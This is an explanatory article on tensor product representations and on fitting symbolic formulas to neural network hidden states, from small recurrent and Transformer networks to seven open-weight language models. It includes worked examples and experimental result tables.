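# Symbolic approximations of neural network representations and their use in editing behaviour

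## How can a vector hold a symbolic structure?

A symbolic approximation of a neural network is a formula that produces a vector close to the one the network computes for the same input. The formula takes a list of discrete items and their positions, such as the words of a sentence and their grammatical functions. The network's vectors are long lists of numbers that nobody can read, but the formula is readable because it has a separate term for each item. Researchers can also use the formula to edit a vector by replacing the term for one word with the term for another, then check whether the network behaves as if its input had been different. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to seven large language models.

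The mathematics is much older than these models. Smolensky (1990) developed it in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, in response to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that neural networks were fundamentally inadequate for representing structured information. The paper gives a method for writing a structure into a vector and reading it out again.

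### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. The model starts from one vector per token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes a new vector for every token that includes information from other tokens as well. *Neurocompositional computing* (Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes this step as a weighted sum of information from the vectors that encode the other symbols. In models that write text from left to right, a token's vector can contain information only from that token and the ones before it.

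The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. A 40-layer network produces 560 hidden states for a 14-token sentence, each typically thousands of numbers long.

After a language model computes the last hidden state, it doesn't use the text again to predict the next token. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the final step as Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the vector for the context x and γ(y) is the vector for the candidate token y. The larger their dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries), the more probable the token. So if a model continues "cats chase dogs" differently from "dogs chase cats", the word order must have changed λ(x).

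In a causal intervention, a researcher stops a model's computation partway, overwrites a hidden state, lets the remaining layers continue from the altered vector, and checks whether the output changes as predicted. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, gave a 13-billion-parameter model the prompt "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which should continue with "actor". They then ran the same prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor" and copied single hidden states from that run into the original one. Copying changed the answer at the subject's token in the early layers and at the final token in the late layers, so the information had moved from one token to the other in between.

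A researcher can copy a hidden state without knowing what its numbers represent, but they must know how the contents of a sentence combine into one vector to write a new hidden state from scratch.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The most common answer is the linear representation hypothesis, under which each concept has its own vector and a hidden state is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with two-number vectors. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], the vector for "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5]. Adding a concept moves the hidden state in the same direction, whatever other concepts are present.

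The idea that features are directions has roots in a 2013 finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as though one direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 16 papers using the name of the hypothesis by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. The evidence it collects is mixed. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one. Strengthening a single "Golden Gate Bridge" feature inside Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, however, steered its text towards the bridge. Some models place the days of the week around a circle, so the claim that every feature is a direction looks false. There is plenty of support for the weaker claim that some features are directions, though Lee and colleagues point out that it is very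 hard to refute.

A network can represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. A space of a thousand dimensions has only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, far fewer than the concepts a language model handles, but a network can also use directions that are almost perpendicular, with a little interference between them. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes this idea as the superposition hypothesis.

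Many of the features in this literature, such as sentiment, gender or truthfulness, are properties that a text has or lacks more or less as a whole. A sum of feature vectors is less suited to representing how the parts of a text are arranged.

### The binding problem

If each word in "cats chase dogs" is a concept, the hidden state is e(cats) + e(chase) + e(dogs). For "dogs chase cats" it is e(dogs) + e(chase) + e(cats), which is the same vector because the order of addition doesn't matter. Everything computed from the hidden state would then be the same for both sentences. The same goes for 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P".

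Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, which they first encountered in thinking about brains. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, use the example of a visual scene with a pink cube on the left, a green pyramid in the middle and a red cylinder on the right. To answer "what is the left-most object?" from memory, a system must have stored which object was in which location, as well as the objects and locations themselves. An older name for the failure to keep such pairings is the superposition catastrophe. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, give a minimal case. If the units for "a" and "b" are activated together, and those for "b" and "c" are then added, the units for all three are active with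 no record of which were paired.

A vector code for language has to distinguish how parts are grouped as well as their order, which is only the simplest kind of arrangement. For example, "unlockable" can mean "impossible to lock" or "possible to unlock". Smolensky and colleagues trace the first meaning to the grouping [un [lock able]] and the second to [[un lock] able], which have the same three parts in the same order.

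### Fillers, roles and the tensor product

Smolensky's method begins by describing a structure as a set of pairs. Each pair matches an element of the structure, called a filler, with the position it occupies, called a role. With the roles "first", "second" and "third", the string *aba* becomes {a in first, b in second, a in third}. The set can be unordered because the roles record each letter's position.

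The mathematics allows any choice of roles. Smolensky compares numbered positions with roles defined by neighbours, such as "preceded by x and followed by y". Neighbour roles suit tasks in which context matters more than absolute position, such as forming the past tense of English verbs, where the ending depends on the sound just before it. But they lose information, because *aaa* and *aaaa* yield the same set of pairs. Numbered positions give different strings different sets of pairs, but a vector that has to hold *ab* and *cd* at once is then identical to one that holds *ad* and *cb*. For the two readings of "unlockable", the natural roles are places in a tree, with "lock" as the left branch of the right branch in one reading and the right branch of the left branch in the other.

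Next, every filler gets a vector f and every role gets a vector r. Binding a filler to its role means taking the tensor product f ⊗ r, which for two ordinary vectors is a table of all the products of an entry of f with an entry of r. If f has 10 numbers and r has 6, the result is a 10-by-6 matrix. The Tensor Product Representation (TPR) of the whole structure is the sum of these matrices:

TPR = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

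The formula still combines vectors by addition, as in the linear representation hypothesis, but it first multiplies each one by a role vector, which preserves the arrangement. If every role had the same vector r, the formula would reduce to (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) ⊗ r, and the order would be lost again.

### A worked example

Take two letters and two positions, with the following vectors:

- fillers: f_A = (1, 0) and f_B = (0, 1)
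- roles: r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (1, 1)

A bare sum of filler vectors gives (1, 1) for AB and (1, 1) for BA. For the TPR, write each matrix as a list of its rows. In AB, the letter A is in first position and B in second:

f_A ⊗ r₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

f_B ⊗ r₂ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

AB = [[1, 0], [1, 1]]

In BA the letters change places:

f_B ⊗ r₁ = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]

f_A ⊗ r₂ = [[1, 1], [0, 0]]

BA = [[1, 1], [1, 0]]

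The two strings now have different codes. It remains to get the letters back, which Smolensky calls unbinding. For each role this takes an unbinding vector u whose dot product with that role's vector is 1 and with every other role's vector is 0. Here u₁ = (1, −1) works for first position, since r₁·u₁ = 1 and r₂·u₁ = 1 − 1 = 0. For second position u₂ = (0, 1) works, since r₁·u₂ = 0 and r₂·u₂ = 1. Multiplying the matrix for AB by each of them gives:

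AB u₁ = (1×1 + 0×(−1), 1×1 + 1×(−1)) = (1, 0) = f_A

AB u₂ = (1×0 + 0×1, 1×0 + 1×1) = (0, 1) = f_B

For AB, the vector for first position returns A and the vector for second position returns B. The same two vectors applied to BA return B and then A. This works because multiplying f ⊗ r by u gives f times the number r·u, which is 1 for the filler in the chosen position and 0 for all the others.

The role vectors in this example overlap on purpose. If r₂ were (0, 1), the matrix for AB would have f_A as its first column and f_B as its second, so each position would have its own column. Many early neural network models kept positions separate in this way, and Smolensky shows that they are special cases of the TPR. In general, every number in the matrix may depend on every letter in the string.

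### When unbinding is exact

Smolensky proves that unbinding recovers every filler without error if each role holds at most one filler and the vectors of the roles in use are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

Both conditions are easy to break. If A and B are both in first position, unbinding that position returns f_A + f_B, a blend of the two. Independence fails if the example gains a third position with r₃ = (2, 1), which equals r₁ + r₂. The letter A alone in third position then has the same matrix as the string AA in first and second position, f_A ⊗ r₃ = f_A ⊗ r₁ + f_A ⊗ r₂ = [[2, 1], [0, 0]], so no procedure can tell them apart. The number of independent roles cannot exceed the number of entries in each role vector, which is two here.

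Beyond that limit the code degrades gradually. Smolensky also analyses a simpler kind of unbinding, which uses the role vector itself in place of u and so can be applied to any set of roles. If the role vectors are perpendicular, it returns the right filler up to a scale factor. If they overlap, it mixes in the other fillers. When unbinding role i, the filler from role j has weight (r_i·r_j)/(r_i·r_i) relative to the right one. In the example, multiplying AB by r₁ gives (1, 1), where the wrong letter is as strong as the right one. Multiplying by r₂ gives (1, 2), where the right letter is twice as strong. When the overlaps are small, so are the errors, and picking the nearest known filler still gives the correct answer. McCoy and colleagues note that in practice unbinding can stay highly accurate without full independence.

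### From a matrix to a hidden state

A TPR is a matrix with a shape fixed by the lengths of f and r, whereas a hidden state is a vector of whatever length the network's designers chose. The symbolic approximations in the recent work therefore use a linearly transformed TPR:

hidden state ≈ W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b

This step lays the rows of the matrix end to end as one long vector, multiplies that vector by a matrix W, and adds a constant vector b. The 1990 theory did not include it. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues introduced it in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), when they first fitted TPRs to trained networks, and found that they needed it for the fit.

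One reason to use W is that it lets the researcher choose the lengths of the filler and role vectors freely. Without W, the matrix would need exactly as many entries as the network's hidden state. If the hidden state had 127 entries, a prime number, the matrix would have to be 127 by 1 or 1 by 127, so either each filler or each role would be represented by a single number.

The other reason is that a network might hold a valid TPR with its entries shuffled, or with the whole space rotated and stretched, and this could still count as the same code. McCoy and colleagues compare this to measuring height in metres or in feet. Temperature is a slightly closer analogy, because converting Celsius to Fahrenheit takes a multiplication (like W) and an added constant (like b). Deciding which representations count as the same is a substantive choice. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group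 Action* (2026) concludes that even the simpler linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. The claim in the TPR work is that hidden states are TPRs up to a linear transformation.

To see the effect, let the rows of W be (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −1, 0), and let b = (0, −1, 3). The four two-letter strings then turn into hidden states of three numbers:

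| String | TPR matrix | Rows end to end | After W and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | [[2, 1], [0, 0]] | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 5) |
| AB | [[1, 0], [1, 1]] | (1, 0, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 3) |
| BA | [[1, 1], [1, 0]] | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 3) |
| BB | [[0, 0], [2, 1]] | (0, 0, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

The letters are hard to recognise in the last column, but replacing A with B in second position still adds the same vector, (0, 1, −2), whatever the first letter is. This is the change from AA to AB and also from BA to BB. Edits to a model's behaviour rely on this regularity. Reading the letters back out now takes one more step, which is to undo W and b as far as possible. Zhang and McCoy do this first, then unbind, and then compare the result with the known filler vectors.

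### The rival account: one concept for each pair

A defender of the linear representation hypothesis could answer the binding problem without tensor products by treating "cats as subject" and "dogs as object" as concepts, each with its own vector. The sum for "cats chase dogs" would then differ from the sum for "dogs chase cats".

A network can represent a structure by dedicating a separate unit to each pair of element and position, but Smolensky's short 1987 paper *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, which first set out the TPR, identifies three drawbacks. The number of units required is the number of elements times the number of positions, and most units are inactive at any moment. The network cannot represent structures beyond a fixed length. It also cannot take advantage of similarities between elements, because each pair has its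 own unit.

The current version of the rival account gives each pair a direction instead of a unit. This greatly weakens the objection about units, because a large space has room for many nearly perpendicular directions. But the network must still learn a separate vector for each pair, and a vocabulary of 20,000 words and 50 grammatical positions makes a million pairs. The TPR needs 20,050 vectors, one for each word and each position. Zhang and McCoy call the number of pair concepts needed for natural language hopelessly large, and for the same reason McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to work this way.

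That argument is good for language in general but weak for small tasks. Some of the networks McCoy and colleagues study handle strings of up to six letters. Twenty-six letters in six positions make 156 letter-position pairs, and a network could plausibly learn a separate vector for each.

A TPR is also a special case of the rival formula. It is a sum with one term per pair, but each term must be a product f ⊗ r, where the filler vector f is the same in every role and the role vector r is the same for every filler. The regularity in the table above fits both accounts, because separate vectors for "A in second" and "B in second" could produce the same constant difference.

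Unobserved pairs can help distinguish a tensor product representation (TPR) from one that treats each pair as a separate concept. Suppose the letter C has appeared only in first position, where its matrix is [[3, 0], [2, 0]]. Under a TPR with r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (1, 1), C's filler vector must be (3, 2), so its matrix in second position must be (3, 2) ⊗ (1, 1) = [[3, 3], [2, 2]]. If pairs are separate concepts, "C in second" could be any vector, and data about first position would not help to find it. McCoy and colleagues test this by withholding some pairs when they fit a TPR to a network, then evaluating the fit on those pairs.

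### Other vector codes for symbols

The TPR belongs to a family of methods called vector symbolic architectures or hyperdimensional computing. Kleyko and colleagues list holographic reduced representations and binary spatter codes among the notable members. One reason for alternatives to the TPR is that its representations grow with each binding. Binding two vectors of length N by the tensor product produces N² numbers, and binding the result to a third vector of length N produces N³.

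Holographic reduced representations, which Tony Plate introduced in 1991, keep the length at N. They bind two vectors by circular convolution, which sums the entries of the tensor product matrix along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges. For a 2-by-2 matrix, the two sums are top left plus bottom right and top right plus bottom left. In the worked example, AB becomes (2, 1) and BA becomes (1, 2), so half the storage is enough to tell them apart. But AA also becomes (2, 1), the same as AB. Practical systems use long random vectors, which turn a collision like this one into noise spread over many entries. For random vectors whose entries have variance 1, Hiratani and Sompolinsky measured a mean squared error of 1/2 when recovering a filler from a single bound pair. The best code of the same length that they found by numerical search reduced the error to 1/5.

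Adding along diagonals is a linear operation on the matrix, so some choice of W performs it. The same is true of many other ways of binding. Hiratani and Sompolinsky write the k-th entry of a bound pair as the sum of P_ijk f_i r_j over all i and j, where P is a fixed table of coefficients. Both the tensor product and circular convolution fit this formula. The products f_i r_j are the entries of f ⊗ r, so the coefficients P are the entries of W.

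Binary spatter codes use long strings of bits and bind two strings by writing a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree. If +1 stands for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1, binding multiplies corresponding entries. These products form the main diagonal of the tensor product matrix, which a suitable W can pick out. The codes then merge several bound pairs by majority vote at each position. This vote is a sum followed by a threshold, and the linear formula covers only the sum.

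McCoy and colleagues conclude that all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of the linearly transformed TPR. The formula can therefore fit a trained network whichever of these codes the network uses, but a good fit does not show which one it is. A network that compresses its pairs by circular convolution and one that keeps the full tensor product could both fit the formula well. McCoy and colleagues accept this limit, and their hypothesis covers only what these architectures share: multiplication binds each filler to its role, and addition combines the pairs.

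## How is a symbolic approximation fitted to a network?

To fit the formula W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b to a trained network, a researcher has to find the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the constant vector b. McCoy and colleagues do this with a procedure they call DISCOVER ("DISsecting COmpositionality in VEctor Representations"). They treat the formula as a small network, train it to imitate the vectors of the network under study, and check whether the rest of that network still works when it receives the imitations instead of the originals.

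### The procedure step by step

DISCOVER is easiest to follow on a network with two parts: an encoder that turns the input into a single vector, and a decoder that produces the output from that vector. McCoy and colleagues begin with a network that reverses lists of letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. Its encoder and decoder are both gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process a sequence one item at a time and update a single vector at each step. The researchers trained ten copies, and all ten reversed every list in a test set correctly. The decoder does not receive the list, so the encoder's final vector must contain the list's letters and their positions.

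1. Freeze the trained network, which is the target model, and record the vector its encoder produces for each training list.
2. Choose the fillers and the roles. The fillers here are the letters. The roles are a guess about how the network keeps track of position, and each such guess is a role scheme.
3. Train the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b together to minimise the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the formula's vectors and the encoder's. The decoder plays no part in this step.
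4. Feed the formula's vectors for new lists to the target model's own decoder, without any further training of either.
5. Count the lists for which the decoder's whole output is correct. Their share of the test set is the approximation accuracy.

In the letter experiments, the filler and role vectors have 20 entries each, so the TPR has 400 numbers. W compresses these to the 64 numbers of the GRU's vector. With 26 letters and 21 roles, the symbolic model has about 26,600 adjustable numbers, nearly all of them in W.

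The last two steps are necessary because a squared error is hard to interpret. Depending on its direction, an error of a given size may have no effect on the decoder's output or may change one letter into another. Approximation accuracy is a strict measure, because a single wrong letter makes the whole list count as a failure and the decoder has not been trained on the formula's vectors.

### Five guesses about position

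For the list Q M Z C, the five role schemes that McCoy and colleagues tried assign these roles:

| Letter | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | first | fourth-to-last | (0, 3) | #_M | present |
| M | second | third-to-last | (1, 2) | Q_Z | present |
| Z | third | second-to-last | (2, 1) | M_C | present |
| C | fourth | last | (3, 0) | Z_# | present |

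A bidirectional role gives the number of letters on each side, so M has one letter to its left and two to its right. Wickelroles, named after Wayne Wickelgren's 1969 work, are the neighbour roles that Smolensky discussed, with # marking the edge of the list. Bag-of-words gives every letter the same role. It records how often each letter occurs but not the order of the letters, so it serves as the null hypothesis.

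Each scheme imposes equations that a network's vectors could easily violate. If v(…) is the formula's vector for a list, left-to-right roles require that

v(Q M Z) − v(Q S) + v(V S) = v(V M Z)

Subtracting v(Q S) from v(Q M Z) removes "Q in first" and "S in second". Adding v(V S) puts back "S in second" and introduces "V in first", which leaves v(V M Z). The equation fails under right-to-left roles because Q is third-to-last in Q M Z but second-to-last in Q S, so the two Q terms don't cancel. A GRU applies nonlinear functions at every step, and nothing in its design makes its vectors obey such equations.

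For the reversing GRU, bidirectional roles gave an approximation accuracy of at least 99.98% in all ten copies. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, while left-to-right roles and bag-of-words did badly. This makes sense because the network outputs the last letter first.

Approximation accuracy depends both on whether the formula holds the right information and on whether it arranges that information in the way the decoder can read. The gap between the two one-way schemes helps to show that arrangement matters. Either scheme can represent any list exactly, and both use six role vectors, so they would score alike if accuracy depended only on holding the right information.

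The bidirectional scheme is a fairly weak hypothesis because it has a separate set of roles for each list length. The role (1, 2), for example, can occur only in a list of four letters. Lists of up to six letters require 21 roles in all, and the role for second position in a four-letter list need have nothing in common with the role for second position in a five-letter list.

### The first experiments, on digits

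McCoy and colleagues introduced the procedure in their 2018 paper on recurrent networks, where they call the fitted formula a Tensor Product Decomposition Network and the approximation accuracy "substitution accuracy". They trained GRUs on sequences of up to six digits, with five copies of each network. The tasks were copying, reversing, sorting into ascending order, and interleaving, which takes digits alternately from the left and right ends (4,3,6,5,1,3 becomes 4,3,3,1,6,5). When the encoder and the decoder both worked in one direction, the average approximation accuracies were:

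| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Bag-of-words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Reversing | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Interleaving | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Sorting | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The copying network mainly represents position by counting from the left but keeps some information about the other end, which McCoy and colleagues call "mildly bidirectional" roles. *Uncovering compositional structure in neural networks* uses this to explain why one copying network had over 99% accuracy on its test set but failed on most single-digit sequences. Under bidirectional roles, a lone digit is both first and last, a role that never occurs in longer sequences, and the training data contained very few single digits.

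Sorting is the exception in the table. Bag-of-words came within three points of the best scheme on this task, where the order of the input does not affect the output.

The procedure can also fail. When the encoder and decoder were both bidirectional, no role scheme exceeded 0.18 for copying. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks might use untested roles or a code that is not a TPR. They might also have no robust code at all, since they copied only 83% of sequences correctly. But poor performance cannot be the whole explanation, because a unidirectional encoder with a bidirectional decoder copied 95% of sequences correctly and the best scheme still reached only 0.40.

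The reverse combination, a two-way encoder with a one-way decoder, gave 0.92 with bidirectional roles. With a third kind of decoder, which builds its output along the branches of a tree, only tree-position roles fitted the vectors well. They reached 0.88 even when the encoder read from left to right. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the decoder largely determines which roles a network learns.

They also tested variants of the formula on the reversing network. Without W, accuracy never exceeded 0.1%. With W, it was 99% when the role vectors had six entries, 67% with five and 37% with four, even though the filler vectors grew longer as the role vectors shrank. Smolensky's condition for exact unbinding is that the role vectors are linearly independent, which for six right-to-left positions requires vectors of at least six entries.

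Replacing the tensor product with an entry-by-entry product of 60-number vectors worked just as well (approximation accuracy 0.99) and used a fifth of the parameters. Circular convolution at the same size reached 0.96 with right-to-left roles but only 0.07 with bidirectional ones. Any right-to-left code can also be written with bidirectional roles by ignoring the count from the left, so the training in step 3 must have missed a good solution. Because training can fail this way, low accuracy is weaker evidence against a role scheme than high accuracy is for it.

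### Sentence embeddings

The same paper applied the procedure to four existing models that turn an English sentence into one vector. InferSent and SPINN were trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Skip-thought was trained to predict neighbouring sentences, and the Stanford sentiment model to rate the sentiment of film reviews. SPINN and the sentiment model are tree-based, meaning they combine words in the order given by a sentence's parse tree.

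These models have no decoder to reconstruct the sentence, so McCoy and colleagues trained a classifier on each model's real vectors, froze it, and counted how often it gave the same answer for the formula's vectors as for the real ones. The table shows this agreement for the inference task, along with the squared error as a fraction of the error on random vectors. "Best structured" is the best result from any scheme other than bag-of-words.

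| Model | Error, bag-of-words | Error, best structured | Agreement, bag-of-words | Agreement, best structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Skip-thought | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Stanford sentiment model | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| SPINN | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

Tree roles raised the agreement by 18 percentage points for the two tree-based models, a substantial gain, though unsurprising for models built around trees. McCoy and colleagues call the gains from structure modest, which is fair for InferSent but not for these two models. Skip-thought's 0.37 is close to what guessing among three answers would give, so the formula failed for that model whatever the roles. On the other tasks (sentiment, paraphrase and similarity of meaning), structured roles made no marked difference for any model.

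The paper tentatively concludes that these vectors are mostly a bag of words with some incomplete structural information. A separate test with analogies supports the claim that they contain some structure. Under some role schemes, but not others, the vector for "I see now" minus the vector for "I see" should equal the vector for "you know now" minus the vector for "you know". Across a set of such equations, bag-of-words was the worst fit for all four models. The sorting result suggests that the structure is so faint because a network seems to record order only if its training task requires it. The inference task may not require it, since other researchers had already scored well on that task with a model that ignores word order.

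### Letters in four architectures

All the digit networks were recurrent. In 2026 McCoy and colleagues tested whether the result depended on that, with lists of one to six capital letters, 50,000 of them for training and 5,000 for testing. The tasks were copying, reversing and interleaving, and the networks were of four kinds:

- **Multi-layer perceptrons** process the whole list at once, padded to six places, and pass it through a vector of 64 numbers.
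- **GRUs** read the list one letter at a time.
- **Transformers** produce one vector per letter, and the decoder can consult all of them.
- **Bottleneck Transformers** are the same, except that the decoder can consult only the vector at the first position.

In an ordinary Transformer, each vector may need to hold only the letter at its own position, so the researchers fitted each vector as a single filler-role pair. This fit tests how a letter combines with its position, but not whether one vector can be the sum of several pairs. In the bottleneck version, which the researchers designed for this study, one vector has to hold the entire list. This is possible because the encoder lets every position use information from every other position.

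Ten runs of each architecture on each task gave 120 networks, all with near-perfect scores. Fitting all five role schemes to each network produced 600 symbolic models. With bidirectional roles, average approximation accuracy was above 0.99 for eleven of the twelve combinations of architecture and task. The exception was bottleneck Transformers that reversed lists, which averaged 0.973. Bag-of-words roles failed in every case. Left-to-right roles generally did better than right-to-left roles for copying and worse for reversing, and neither worked for most interleaving networks. Wickelroles always did worse than bidirectional roles, although there are 729 wickelroles and only 21 bidirectional roles.

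As a control, McCoy and colleagues trained the same architectures to put the letters in alphabetical order. Bag-of-words then gave at least a reasonable fit for all four, which is evidence that the procedure does not find order in every network regardless of the task. However, bidirectional roles still fit better than bag-of-words for most architectures, so the networks had kept some trace of the input order. The best fits were also less close than before, ranging from 0.979 for the perceptrons and the bottleneck Transformers to 0.871 for the ordinary Transformers.

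For the perceptrons and the ordinary Transformers, the best scheme was one the researchers added for this task, in which a letter's role is its position when the list is sorted alphabetically. In Q M Z C, C is first and M is second. The set of letters determines these roles, so they add no information to a bag of words, and any improvement over it must come from a better match to the arrangement of the vectors.

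### Learning the roles instead of guessing them

Step 2 depends on a researcher thinking of the right roles. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, automated this step with a network called ROLE. They applied it to a GRU that translated commands into actions in SCAN, a synthetic task where "jump opposite left" means turn left, turn left, jump. The GRU got 98.5% of test commands right, but the usual role schemes did not fit it. Wickelroles reached 44.0%, and none of the others exceeded 10.7%.

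ROLE begins with a dictionary of 50 role vectors, v₁ to v₅₀, which have no assigned meaning. A recurrent network reads the command and gives each word a set of weights a₁ to a₅₀ that add up to 1. The word's role vector is the weighted average:

r = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₅₀v₅₀

Training adjusts the weights, role vectors, filler vectors, W and b together to minimise the same squared error as before, plus a penalty that pushes each word towards a single role. One term of the penalty is the sum of a(1 − a) over all weights a, which is zero only if every weight is 0 or 1. Another term discourages two words in the same command from sharing a role.

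With blended roles, the approximation accuracy was 94.8%. When Soulos and colleagues rounded each word to its strongest role after training, accuracy fell to 81.7%, because ROLE had trained on blends. They then used the rounded roles as labels and fitted the ordinary formula from scratch, which gave 92.4%. That figure is the fairest to compare with the hand-made schemes, because the refitted formula has only a fixed set of role vectors. ROLE's recurrent network sees the whole command before it assigns any role, so with blended roles it could do some of the encoding that the formula is supposed to describe.

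ROLE used 16 of its 50 roles, and Soulos and colleagues worked out by hand what they meant. Their description has 47 rules and predicts every role correctly in 98.7% of the 20,910 possible commands. Role 30 occurs only in commands with "and", and role 17 only in commands with "after", which reverses the order of the actions. Most of the other roles mark a position within one half of a command. In "jump around left after walk thrice", "left" has role 8 as the last word before "after", and "thrice" has role 46 as the last word of the command. A command's last word is informative because "twice" and "thrice" can only appear at the end of a half. Each rule is simple, but the whole set would have been hard to guess in advance. Soulos and colleagues also used these roles to edit the GRU's vectors.

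For the sentence-embedding models, learned roles gave much the same results as guessed ones. Compared with bag-of-words, ROLE reduced the squared error by about 7% for InferSent, 21% for SPINN and 41% for the sentiment model, but its error was slightly higher for Skip-thought. Soulos and colleagues found no evidence of compositional structure in these results. They cited a more encouraging result from Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, who had fitted the formula to BERT, an early Transformer language model, and found that tree positions worked better than left-to-right or right-to-left roles.

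Despite ROLE's success, McCoy and colleagues returned to hand-made roles in 2026. Their hypothesis concerns how a network represents features, which they treat as a separate question from what features it represents. In a domain such as arithmetic or simple sentences, a researcher already has a good idea of the relevant positions, so a poor fit is better evidence against the hypothesis than it would be if the roles came from an automatic search, which could itself have gone wrong. However, the method works only where someone can list the fillers and roles in advance, and McCoy and colleagues expect that broader kinds of text will require learned roles again.

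### Why a good fit can overstate what the network holds

If a network records only how far each letter is from the start of the list, bidirectional roles will still fit it perfectly. Training can give the roles (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) and so on the same vector, which then means "second" regardless of the count from the right. The symbolic model has 21 roles in this case, although the network distinguishes only six.

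A high approximation accuracy therefore shows that the symbolic model contains enough information to stand in for the network's vectors, but the model may also contain information that the vectors lack. To check, a researcher would have to simplify the model, for example by merging roles, until any further simplification lowered the accuracy. For the copying GRU of 2018, merging all roles with the same count from the left lowers the accuracy from 0.99 to 0.87, so that network's vectors did contain some information about the count from the right. McCoy and colleagues did not simplify their models in this way in 2026 because they wanted to find out whether any TPR fits, not which one is simplest.

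The formula can also fit a network that lacks the regularity it describes. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, W can store an unrelated vector for every pair of letter and position, as in the rival account that treats each pair as a separate concept. McCoy and colleagues tested this on two artificial encoders with random, untrained weights. One computed a TPR, and the other gave each pair its own random vector. Decoders learned to copy lists from both with over 99% accuracy, and DISCOVER fitted both well when its training data included every pair. When the researchers withheld some pairs, it still predicted the TPR encoder's vectors but failed completely on the other encoder's.

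## How closely do symbolic formulas match large language models?

Most of the small networks had to encode their whole input in one vector. A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer, so a researcher must decide which of them to approximate. McCoy and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they approximated only the hidden state of the full stop after a list or sentence, in seven models. In the second, they replaced every hidden state that depends on the question in one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, and checked whether the model still gave the right answer.

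### The full stop as a record of the sentence

In a model that processes text from left to right, the full stop is the first token whose hidden state can contain information about the whole sentence. Earlier studies found sentence-level information in the hidden states at punctuation marks, such as whether a statement is true or has positive sentiment. One study reconstructed much of the preceding text from these hidden states.

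The seven models are Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. All are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and inspect their hidden states, which have between 1,600 and 5,376 entries. In each model McCoy and colleagues took the full stop's hidden state at five layers, spaced evenly from the first to the last. They used three sets of inputs:

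- **Lists** contain three to five different nouns from a set of 300, as in "Here is a list of words: lion, trouble, kindness."
- **Subject-verb-object sentences** all follow the template of "The spy helped the poet." With 80 occupations for the two nouns and 16 verbs, there are 102,400 of them.
- **Complex sentences** come from a small grammar that produces passives, relative clauses and combinations of clauses, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer."

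The letter networks already had a decoder that turned their vector into an output. A language model has no decoder for reconstructing a sentence from the hidden state at its full stop, so the researchers trained a six-layer Transformer to do this. It receives only that hidden state and writes out the words before the full stop. They trained five decoders for each combination of model, layer and input set, 525 in all, and counted an output as correct only if every word was right.

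Every decoder scored 100% on the subject-verb-object sentences, even at the first layer. Accuracy was typically above 85% for lists and above 50% for complex sentences. These are good scores for reproducing a sentence exactly from one vector, and a decoder could not reach them without information about word order.

The researchers then fitted the symbolic formula to the same hidden states and gave its vectors to the decoders, which had never received such vectors in training. The results depended on the role scheme:

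| Input | Best roles | Result | Roles that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | Bidirectional | About as accurate as the real hidden states | Preceding word; bag-of-words |
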